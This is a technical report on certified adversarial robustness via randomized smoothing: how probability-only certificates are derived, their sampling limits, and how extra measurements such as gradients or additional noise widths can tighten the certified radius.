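# Adversarial robustness certificates that use the geometry of the decision boundary, not class probabilities alone

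## What a robustness certificate guarantees and what information it may use

A robustness certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one input, that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the classifier's prediction. Randomized smoothing is the most scalable way to produce such proofs for large neural networks. It runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added, counts how often each prediction occurs, and derives a guarantee from the counts. The guarantee usually depends only on the probability of the most frequent prediction. Two networks can have the same probability but differ greatly in how easily a small change would alter their predictions, and the guarantee has to hold even for the one whose predictions are easier to change. This report covers what other information about a network can be obtained and how much it improves the guarantee.

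### Attacks, boundaries and proofs

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a deliberately chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness in both support vector machines and neural networks. Newer models still have this weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255 and often got current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to report objects that were not in the original picture. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

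Calling a change to an image "small" requires a way to measure its size. Most of the work covered here uses the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale for pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of ℓ2 size 1 could move one pixel through all 255 steps of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

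An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into decision regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. An adversarial example is a point slightly beyond the boundary. The distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary is therefore the largest radius that any certificate can correctly guarantee for that input.

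An attack that succeeds at distance 0.8 shows that the boundary is no farther away than 0.8. A failed attack shows very little, because a better search might have succeeded. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and circumvented seven of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a longer history in which each defence answers particular attacks and the next attack gets past it. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and this bound holds whatever method the attacker uses.

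*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete. A "yes" guarantees that the prediction is stable, but there may be no attack even when the answer is "no". A "no" can mean that the decision boundary is close to the input or that the proof method used too loose a bound, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

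A certificate shows that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every possible input, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least r. An ℓ2 ball also leaves out rotations and many other changes that no person would notice, so stability within the ball is necessary for robustness but, as Rando and colleagues stress, not sufficient.

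### The smoothed classifier and its class probability

A constraint solver can settle the question exactly for a small enough network, given the network and the allowed changes. For common networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), this problem is NP-complete, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's interior by building a different classifier around the original model, which is called the base classifier.

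The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. Each copy is made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the base classifier answers "heron" on 93% of all possible noisy copies, the smoothed classifier returns "heron" with a class probability $p_A$ of 0.93. When an attacker moves the input a short distance, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies given each label can change only slightly. The certified radius is a distance within which this change provably cannot alter the most common label. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still have an adversarial example very close to the input.

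Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure first draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and converts the count into a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. With the error rate α set to 0.001, the true $p_A$ is at or above the bound with probability at least 99.9% over the random draws. If the bound does not exceed 1/2, the procedure abstains. A lower bound is enough because the certified radius grows with $p_A$, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) show in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, so underestimating $p_A$ gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

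Sampling also caps the bound at $\alpha^{1/n}$, which it reaches when all n copies receive the same label. The cap is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies and 0.9966 for 2,000. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Seven years later, Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 model runs per image as their baseline and still consider that too much computation for many deployments.

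The measured quantity must also be the probability of a fixed event over all noisy copies. If an engineer discards the copies that look implausible, the winning label's share of the rest is a ratio whose denominator, the probability of keeping a copy, can change as the input moves. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting this ratio into the ordinary formula can certify a ball with a decision boundary running through it. The event that a copy is kept and gets the winning label is fixed, and its probability does give a valid certificate.

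### A minimum over everything consistent with the measurements

The attacker may choose any of infinitely many shifted inputs, and one has measured the vote only at the original. To get from the one to the others, Lee and colleagues write the certificate as a minimization. Consider every classifier that would have produced the same measurement. Among them, find the one whose winning label has the lowest probability after the shift. The real base classifier is somewhere in that set, so it does at least as well. If even the worst member keeps the winning label above 1/2, the answer is safe. (For Gaussian noise and a single measured probability, the worst member has a flat boundary that cuts the space into two half-spaces.)

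As a toy example, let inputs be whole numbers on a line, and let the noise move an input to any of the five positions within distance 2, each with probability 1/5. For an input at 0, suppose the base classifier returns the winning label at four of the five positions from −2 to 2, so $p_A$ = 0.8. If an attacker moves the input to 2, the noise reaches positions 0 to 4. The labels at 3 and 4 are unknown, and the one position known to have a different label could be 0, 1 or 2. In the worst case, the classifier returns the winning label at only two of the five positions, a probability of 0.4, which is too low to certify a shift of 2. For a shift of 1, the worst case is 0.6, which is high enough to certify.

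If a second probability is measured with wider noise, spread evenly over the nine positions from −4 to 4, and the winning label appears at eight of them, only one position has a different label. The first measurement already showed that this position lies between −2 and 2, so positions 3 and 4 must have the winning label. The worst case after a shift of 2 therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.8, although the base classifier has not changed. Narrower noise over −1 to 1 would not have raised the worst case. Even if it returned the winning label every time, the position with a different label could still be 2, and the worst case would remain 0.4.

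If exact, the two extra measurements could only have raised the bound or left it unchanged. Each one can only remove classifiers from the set of candidates, and the minimum over a subset is never below the minimum over the full set.

When the measurements are sampled, adding a second fact can make the certificate smaller, because the two noises have to share the runs and the permitted error. In the best case above, splitting 100,000 runs and the 0.1% error rate evenly between two noises lowers the bound on $p_A$ from 0.99993 to 0.99985. If the second fact removes only a few candidates, this loss may well be larger than the gain.

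### The perfect certificate and the underestimation gap

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) defines this picture formally, which makes it possible to measure how much a certificate loses. For two classes, 0 and 1, let $h$ be the base classifier and $q_0$ the noise that defines the smoothed classifier. Let $p(x, h, q_0)$ be the probability that $h$ returns 1 when $q_0$ perturbs the input $x$. The smoothed classifier returns 1 when this probability exceeds 1/2. Assume that it returns 1 at $x$; the other case is symmetrical.

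Someone who knew $h$ completely could work out the lowest probability that any attack of size at most ε can produce. This is the perfect certificate:

$$PC(h, q_0, x, \epsilon) = \inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} p(x+\delta,\, h,\, q_0)$$

In practice one has a finite list $Q$ of noises, which includes $q_0$, and the measured response of $h$ to each. The candidates are all classifiers with the same responses:

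$$\mathcal{G}_Q = \{\, g : p(x, g, q) = p(x, h, q) \ \text{for every } q \in Q \,\}$$

Each candidate $g$ has a perfect certificate of its own. The certificate available from the measurements is the lowest of these, and so the worst case over candidates and attacks together:

$$NC(h, q_0, x, \epsilon, Q) = \inf \{\, PC(g, q_0, x, \epsilon) : g \in \mathcal{G}_Q \,\}$$

The underestimation gap is $\nu = PC - NC$. It is never negative, because $h$ is itself one of the candidates. When $Q$ contains only $q_0$, the result is the probability-only certificate of Cohen and colleagues. Any other member of $Q$ is information noise, which is used for certification but not for prediction.

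In the toy case, suppose the dissenting position is −2. If the attacker moves the input by up to two positions in either direction, at most one of the five positions in reach is the dissenting one, so the perfect certificate for a shift of 2 is 0.8. The probability-only certificate is 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.4 that the wide noise closes completely.

The gap is measured in probability, not distance. A certificate succeeds at size ε when its value exceeds 1/2, and the certified radius is the largest ε up to which it succeeds. The gap therefore changes the result at a given ε only when the perfect certificate exceeds 1/2 and the computed one does not. If the perfect value is 0.95 and the computed value is 0.70, both certificates succeed at that ε, though the gap may change the result at a larger one.

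A "perfect" certificate has perfect knowledge, but the classifier may still not be robust. If a small shift changes the smoothed classifier's answer, the perfect certificate correctly fails there. Closing the gap lets us prove robustness that the classifier already had, without changing its predictions. The other obvious way to get larger radii, adding more smoothing noise, tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

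A two-class analysis can also handle more classes if we group all the losing labels together and check whether the winner keeps more than half of the vote. A majority is sufficient for the winner to stay ahead, but not necessary. Cohen and colleagues use the same grouping in practice.

### What one can know about the decision region

The class probability is the least information a certificate can use. Measuring it takes only queries, so it works on any model, including one that a company offers only through an interface. One can also record the probabilities of all the classes instead of just the most likely one, and Ettedgui and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as slightly better.

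A certificate can also use the gradient of $p_A$, which gives the direction in which $p_A$ changes fastest as the input moves, and how fast. Measuring the gradient rules out many candidates that have the same $p_A$. One could also use second and higher derivatives. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the successive derivatives at a single point are in theory enough to reconstruct a Gaussian-smoothed classifier.

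A certificate can also use class probabilities measured under other noise distributions. Using noise of several widths around the same input shows how the winning label's probability rises or falls with distance, which depends on how the decision boundary bends. This requires more queries and makes the minimization harder, because the worst-case classifier has to match several measurements at once.

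Using known structure means assuming in advance, rather than measuring, that $h$ belongs to some family $\mathcal{F}$, and searching for the worst case only within that family. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees that use each input feature at most once. Another example is a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change per unit of input distance. Brau and colleagues point out that most standard networks have such a constant, but multiplying the layers' constants together usually gives a figure so large that the certified radius is tiny. Getting a useful constant generally requires a network built and trained for the purpose. If $h$ is not in $\mathcal{F}$, the proof is void and nothing in the calculation reveals this, whereas the rate at which a sampled probability misleads is chosen beforehand.

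Full knowledge of the boundary would leave $h$ as the only candidate and bring the gap to zero. For a large network, this is a benchmark rather than a practical method, since Cohen and colleagues thought it computationally infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about such a network's boundary. Finding only the distance from the input to the nearest point on the boundary is a more modest goal, but that distance certifies the base classifier, not the smoothed one.

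## The certificate from class probability alone

The probability-only certificate must hold for the worst decision region consistent with $p_A$. To find that region for an input $x$, Cohen and colleagues fix an attacker's shift vector $\delta$ and look for the region that loses the most probability under it. They then work out which shifts leave that region with a majority.

### Choosing the region that loses the most

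Let $\mu_X(z)$ be the probability density of noisy copies around the original input, and $\mu_Y(z)$ the density around the shifted input. Adding a point $z$ to the winning label's decision region adds $\mu_X(z)$ to the label's probability before the attack and $\mu_Y(z)$ after it. The worst region has total probability $p_A$ before the attack and the lowest possible probability after it.

This is a fractional knapsack problem. A buyer who needs a fixed weight of divisible materials at the lowest total price buys the material with the lowest price per kilogram first, then the next lowest, and takes only part of the last one if necessary. Here the likelihood ratio $\mu_Y(z)/\mu_X(z)$ corresponds to the price per kilogram. The worst region contains the points with the lowest ratios, added in increasing order until the region's probability under $\mu_X$ reaches $p_A$. These points are likely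 under noise around the original input but unlikely under noise around the shifted one. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model in this way.

For a small case, divide the input space into four cells and let $p_A$ = 0.8.

| Cell | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Ratio | Part of the cell in the worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | all |
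| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | all |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | half |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | none |

The first two cells contribute 0.7, and half of the third contributes the remaining 0.1. After the attack, the region has probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45. This is below 1/2, so $p_A$ alone cannot certify this shift.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that no other region keeps less. Let $S$ be the set of points where $\mu_Y(z) \le t\,\mu_X(z)$, with the threshold $t$ set so that $S$ has probability $p_A$ before the attack. Take any rival base classifier whose winning label has probability at least $p_A$, and let $h(z)$ be the probability that it returns that label at $z$. Then

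$$\int \big(h(z) - \mathbf{1}_S(z)\big)\,\big(\mu_Y(z) - t\,\mu_X(z)\big)\,dz \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_S(z)$ is 1 inside $S$ and 0 outside. The inequality holds because neither factor is positive inside $S$ and neither is negative outside it. Multiplying out gives

$$\Pr(\text{rival, after}) - \Pr(S, \text{after}) \;\ge\; t\,\big[\Pr(\text{rival, before}) - \Pr(S, \text{before})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

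Neyman and Pearson proved the lemma in 1933 for statistical tests. A statistician sees one sample, which came from either $X$ or $Y$, and may wrongly answer "$Y$" only at a fixed rate. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the likelihood-ratio test is a most powerful test at that rate, meaning it detects $Y$ as often as possible. For a certificate, the set of points with a losing label takes the place of the test. Its false-alarm rate is $1-p_A$, and its power is the share of noisy copies that get a losing label after the attack. A shift is safe if even the most powerful test with that false-alarm rate detects it less than half the time.

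Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020), reach the same bound without the lemma. They minimize over all functions with values between 0 and 1 and attach a price $\lambda$ to the requirement on $p_A$, which gives

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\, p_A - \int \max\big(0,\; \lambda\mu_X(z) - \mu_Y(z)\big)\,dz\Big\}.$$

In the four-cell case, a multiplier of 1.5 gives 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, as before. A multiplier of 1 gives 0.4, which is lower but still valid, so an imprecise search for the best multiplier can weaken the certificate but not invalidate it. The method also works for other kinds of noise. With Laplace noise of scale $b$, Zhang and colleagues recover a known radius of $-b\log[2(1-p_A)]$ for attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes.

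### Why the worst region is a half-space

With Gaussian noise, the ranking depends on a single coordinate. Let $s = \delta^T(z-x)/\|\delta\|$ be the distance from $x$ to $z$ measured along the direction of the attack. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2s\|\delta\| - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The terms for all the other directions cancel, and the ratio rises with $s$, so taking points from the lowest ratio upward means taking every point with $s$ below some cutoff $c$. The worst region is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ at distance $c$ from the input.

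Before the attack, $s$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The half-space then has probability $\Phi(c/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. This must equal $p_A$, so $c = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The attack moves the mean of $s$ to $\|\delta\|$, which leaves the half-space with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

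The result is above 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Only the length of $\delta$ matters, so the same limit applies in every direction and the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This radius equals $c$, so the certificate is the distance to a flat boundary that would produce the measured class probability.

For $p_A$ = 0.8 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.84 and the radius is 0.42. An attack of that size could change one pixel by 107 of its 255 steps. After a shift of 0.3, at least 60% of the noisy copies still get the winning label. After a shift of 0.5, only 44% might, so the certificate does not cover a shift that large. At the same noise level, the radius grows with $p_A$ as follows.

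| $p_A$ | Certified radius at $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

Doubling the noise usually less than doubles the radius, because $p_A$ usually falls as $\sigma$ rises. If the boundary is flat and 0.42 away, the two effects cancel exactly. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 then lowers $p_A$ from 0.8 to 0.66, and the radius stays at 0.42. More noise increases the radius only if $p_A$ falls more slowly than that.

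The formula does not depend on the number of pixels either. A fixed radius may be a weaker guarantee for a large image than for a small one. Cohen and colleagues argue that the radius can grow with resolution, because a high-resolution image can take more noise per pixel before its content disappears, which allows a larger $\sigma$.

### Using the runner-up's probability

The derivation above requires the winning label to keep a majority. If we also have an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of every other label, the winner only has to stay ahead of its strongest rival. In the worst case there are now two half-spaces at opposite ends of the attack direction. The winning label has the points with the lowest $s$, which lose the most probability, and the runner-up has the points with the highest $s$, which gain the most. After the shift, the runner-up's probability can be as high as $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)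 + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The winner stays ahead for every shift shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If $p_A$ = 0.8 as before and no other label has a probability above 0.05, the radius is 0.62 instead of 0.42. The formula can also certify the top label when its probability is below 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for the top label and 0.2 for the runner-up give a radius of 0.15.

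Grouping the losing labels together sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which turns this formula back into $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues found that this loses little, because noisy copies that don't get the winning label usually get the same other label. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, add that estimating each label's probability separately adds sampling error that grows with the number of classes.

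### The ceiling set by sampling

With exact knowledge of $p_A$ the radius could be arbitrarily large, since $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ goes to infinity as $p_A$ approaches 1. The sampled lower bound, however, cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$ for $n$ noisy copies at error rate $\alpha$, so the largest radius that anyone can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.81$\sigma$. This limit applies even to a base classifier that returns the same label for every input, although its true radius is infinite.

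The ceiling is 2.70$\sigma$ with 2,000 samples, and raising it takes many more. Cohen and colleagues say 4$\sigma$ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5$\sigma$ would take about 24 million. With 100,000 samples, increasing the confidence by reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the ceiling only from 3.81$\sigma$ to 3.74$\sigma$.

The ceiling explains why certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in some published results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma$ = 0.25 has a ceiling of 0.95, and its certified accuracy falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1. On ImageNet with $\sigma$ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.91, and certified accuracy falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2. Some of those images may well be safe at radius 2, but no result from 100,000 samples could prove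 it. Using $\sigma$ = 1 raises certified accuracy at radius 2 to 19% but lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 57% to 44%.

Estimating $p_A$ from samples reduces the radius much less when $p_A$ is moderate. If 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree at $\sigma$ = 0.5, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.796 and the radius falls from 0.42 to 0.41. If 1,600 of 2,000 agree, the radius is about 0.37.

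### The same bound as a limit on slope

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the radius from how fast $p_A$ can change as the input moves. The maximum rate depends on $p_A$. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, it is 0.80 per unit of distance when $p_A$ is 0.5, 0.56 when $p_A$ is 0.8, and 0.05 when $p_A$ is 0.99.

An ordinary Lipschitz constant for $p_A$ has to cover the steepest case everywhere. Salman and colleagues first prove a simple bound of this type, and it never certifies more than about 0.63$\sigma$, even if every noisy copy receives the winning label. They then apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to $p_A$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by just enough to make the maximum slope the same everywhere:

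$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(p_A(x))\right| \le \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}.$$

The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz in the input. The winning label has a majority as long as this quantity is positive, and an attacker has to move the input by at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ to bring the quantity to zero.

The proof solves another knapsack problem. For noise $\varepsilon$ and a unit vector $u$, the slope of $p_A$ along $u$ is the average of $h(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon\cdot u)/\sigma^2$. For a given $p_A$, the slope is steepest when the winning label covers the noisy copies with the largest $\varepsilon\cdot u$, and those copies again fill a half-space. The maximum slope is $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the slope of $p_A$ divided by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$, so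 it is at most $1/\sigma$.

This form also gives upper and lower bounds on the class probability at nearby inputs. If $p_A$ is 0.8 at one input and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $p_A$ is between 0.67 and 0.89 at every input within distance 0.2.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant use a similar rule. For two classes, Levine and colleagues give the certified radius as the size of the score divided by the constant. Brau and colleagues emphasize that such a network needs only one forward pass, because the designer has fixed the constant in the layers. In a smoothed classifier, the constant comes from the noise and holds for every base classifier, but estimating the score takes thousands of runs.

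### What "tight" means

Earlier proofs obtained smaller radii from the same class probabilities. Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data, and Li and colleagues used information theory. Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning that for every shift longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the measured $p_A$ whose smoothed classifier changes its answer under that shift. One such base classifier is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. No proof that uses $p_A$ alone can therefore give a larger radius or extend the certified ball in any direction. A larger certificate requires knowing more about the base classifier or changing the smoothed one.

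The bound is also exact when the base classifier is a two-class linear classifier. The boundary is flat, so Gaussian noise around any input puts more than half of its probability on the input's side. Smoothing therefore leaves every answer unchanged, and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ equals the true distance to the boundary for any $\sigma$, so an attack just beyond the certified radius succeeds.

For other base classifiers, tightness in the first sense does not make the radius accurate. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer at every input, although its certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily small. For Gaussian noise, the half-space is the only worst region, apart from differences with zero probability. Dantzig and Wald (1951) proved more generally, in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, that under a mild restriction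 a best region must satisfy the threshold condition. Any base classifier with a decision region of another shape is therefore more robust than its certificate shows, if only slightly.

### Ties, text and mixed inputs

The Gaussian derivation requires every set of points with the same likelihood ratio to have zero probability. Each such set is a plane, so the requirement holds and the threshold can always be set to match $p_A$ exactly. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) states this requirement explicitly in the lemma.

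Text does not meet the condition. Smoothing a text means replacing some of its tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. The number of possible noisy copies is finite, and large groups of them can share one ratio, like the cells in the table above. The threshold usually falls inside such a group, and the knapsack solution takes a fraction of it. A base classifier that chooses its label at random could match that solution, but a deterministic one must always give the same noisy copy the same label. If each cell in the table is a single noisy copy, the only cells whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.8 are 1, 2 and 4, and their total probability after the attack is 0.7. The fractional bound of 0.45 is valid for that classifier but lower than necessary. A knapsack with indivisible items would give a tighter bound, but it is much harder to solve in general.

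*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the knapsack form to inputs that combine text with an image. Its main example is a safety filter that must judge the two together, since a harmless caption and a harmless picture can make a hateful meme. The attacker may append a limited number of tokens to the text and also change the image by an ℓ2 distance $r$.

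Certifying the text and the image separately does not protect the pair. The likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the text ratio times the image ratio, and the worst region ranks pairs by this product. For each noisy text $z_1$ with text ratio $\gamma_1(z_1)$, the region therefore contains the images for which

$$s \;\le\; \frac{r}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{r}\,\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}.$$

Each noisy text has its own half-space of images, and all of them share one threshold $t$. The more likely the attack makes a text, the fewer images the region includes with it, so separate thresholds for text and images can't describe the region. Adding the image also removes the ties, because the region's probability before the attack rises smoothly with $t$. Exactly one $t$ matches $p_A$, and a simple numerical search finds it. The calculation still has to cover every text the attacker could produce, but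 for the usual kinds of text noise, a symmetry reduces these to one representative case.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on 400 memes that the safety model LLaVA-Guard flags as unsafe only when given the text and image together. They compared average certificates on the 100 memes for which at least one method certified something. Smoothing only the image gave a radius of 3.99 but no protection against added text, while the joint method gave 3.76 and also allowed one added token. Against added text, smoothing only the text certified 3.26 tokens on average and the joint method 3.07. The joint method's guarantees were only slightly weaker on these averages, but with five or more added tokens it could certify almost nothing, even for tiny image changes.

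These radii look much larger than the ImageNet ones mainly because the filter flags a pair when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.0046%, about one noisy copy in 22,000, instead of using a majority vote. For the image alone, the radius becomes $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$, so at $\sigma$ = 1 a class probability of only 1/2 gives a radius of 3.9. Such a low threshold makes "unsafe" verdicts hard to overturn, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless pairs. Computing the full set of joint certificates takes about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 for the image alone, and nearly all of that time is spent running the model. Solving the knapsack problem adds less than a second per example.

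### Several measurements at once

All the certificates so far constrain the decision region with a single number, $p_A$. Chernoff and Scheffé (1952), in *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma*, studied how to choose the best region when it has to satisfy several conditions of this kind. Ettedgui and colleagues use their result for smoothing. Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the densities of several noises around the original input, and let $P_i$ be the measured probability of the winning label under $q_i$. The worst region is

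$$S = \Big\{z : \mu_Y(z) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\, q_i(z)\Big\},$$

with weights $k_i$ that give $S$ probability $P_i$ under each $q_i$. With one noise, this is the ordinary lemma and $k_1$ is the threshold $t$. The proof carries over if we replace $t\mu_X$ by the weighted sum. Every rival classifier has the same measured probabilities as $S$, so the terms with the weights cancel and the rival cannot keep less than $S$ after the attack.

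In the four-cell example, suppose the base classifier returns the winning label in cells 1, 2 and 4, and add a second noise that reaches each cell with probability 0.25. The winning label then has probability 0.8 under the first noise and 0.75 under the second. Each cell's probability after the attack is a weighted sum, namely twice its probability under the second noise minus its probability under the first. For any classifier with these two measurements, the winning label must therefore have probability 2 × 0.75 − 0.8 = 0.7 after the attack, whereas $p_A$ alone guaranteed only 0.45. A weighted sum of real noises will rarely match the shifted noise exactly, but the bound improves as the match gets closer.

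The first noise has a negative weight $k_i$ in this example. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, a negative weight requires an upper bound on $P_i$, whereas a lower bound is enough for a positive one.

Finding the weights is also harder than finding one threshold, because it requires solving $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, each containing an integral over the input space. With a single Gaussian, only the coordinate $s$ mattered. With a second Gaussian of a different width, the distance from $x$ matters too, and the boundary of the worst region is no longer flat. Chernoff and Scheffé's lemma allows conditions involving any integrable function, not just a probability density, so it covers measurements of the gradient of $p_A$ as well as extra noise distributions.

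## How much class probability leaves out

When Gaussian noise with σ = 1 gives the winning label a class probability of 0.8, the probability-only certificate is 0.84 for every base classifier. The smoothed classifier's true radius is the length of the shortest input shift that lowers that probability to 1/2. Depending on the shape of the decision region, this radius can equal the certificate, be 1.5 times as large, or be many times larger.

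### Three regions with the same class probability

The certificate is exact for a half-space, which is the worst region with this class probability. The boundary is 0.84 from the input, and after a shift of length $t$ straight towards it, the winning label has probability $\Phi(0.84 - t)$.

Now let the winning region be a slab, the space between two parallel flat boundaries, with the input halfway between them. A noisy copy stays inside if it moves less than $a$ across the slab in either direction, which happens with probability $2\Phi(a) - 1$. Setting this to 0.8 gives $a = \Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ = 1.28. Shifts along the slab change nothing, and a shift of $t$ across it leaves a probability of

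$$\Phi(1.28 - t) - \Phi(-1.28 - t).$$

This reaches 1/2 at about $t$ = 1.27, where the input is almost at the nearer boundary. Just under half of the noisy copies cross that boundary, and another 0.5% cross the farther one.

For the last region, take a ball centred on the input in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ = 3,072 squared normal variables, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, about 78. The ball holds 80% of the noisy copies if its squared radius is about $d + \Phi^{-1}(0.8)\sqrt{2d}$ = 3,138, so its radius is 56. A shift of length $t$ in any direction raises the average squared distance from the ball's centre to a noisy copy from $d$ to $d + t^2$. About half of the copies are outside once this average reaches the ball's squared radius, which gives

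$$t^2 \approx \Phi^{-1}(p_A)\sqrt{2d}$$

and a true radius of about 8.1. There is no closed formula for the exact probability, but *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) expresses it through the non-central chi-squared distribution, which gives 8.15.

| Winning region | Distance from input to boundary | True radius | Certified radius | True probability after the worst shift of length 1 |
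|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
| Slab | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.600 |
| Ball, $d$ = 3,072 | 56.0 | 8.15 | 0.84 | 0.796 |

For a shift of length 1, the certificate guarantees only 0.437 in all three cases. The underestimation gap is therefore zero for the half-space, 0.16 for the slab and 0.36 for the ball.

The ball withstands the shift so well because the attacker can push in only one direction out of 3,072. A shift of length 1 is as large as the typical noise in that direction, which is enough to move many copies out of a half-space. Whether a copy is inside the ball depends on its squared distance from the center, which combines all the directions. That squared distance already varies by about 78, and the shift adds only 1. The advantage grows with the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 of them, the same calculation gives a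 true radius of 21.5, while the certificate is still 0.84.

The ball is an extreme case. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, so a ball of radius 56 around one image contains all the others. No useful classifier has a region like that at σ = 1. The slab differs less from a half-space, and its certified radius is about a third smaller than the true radius.

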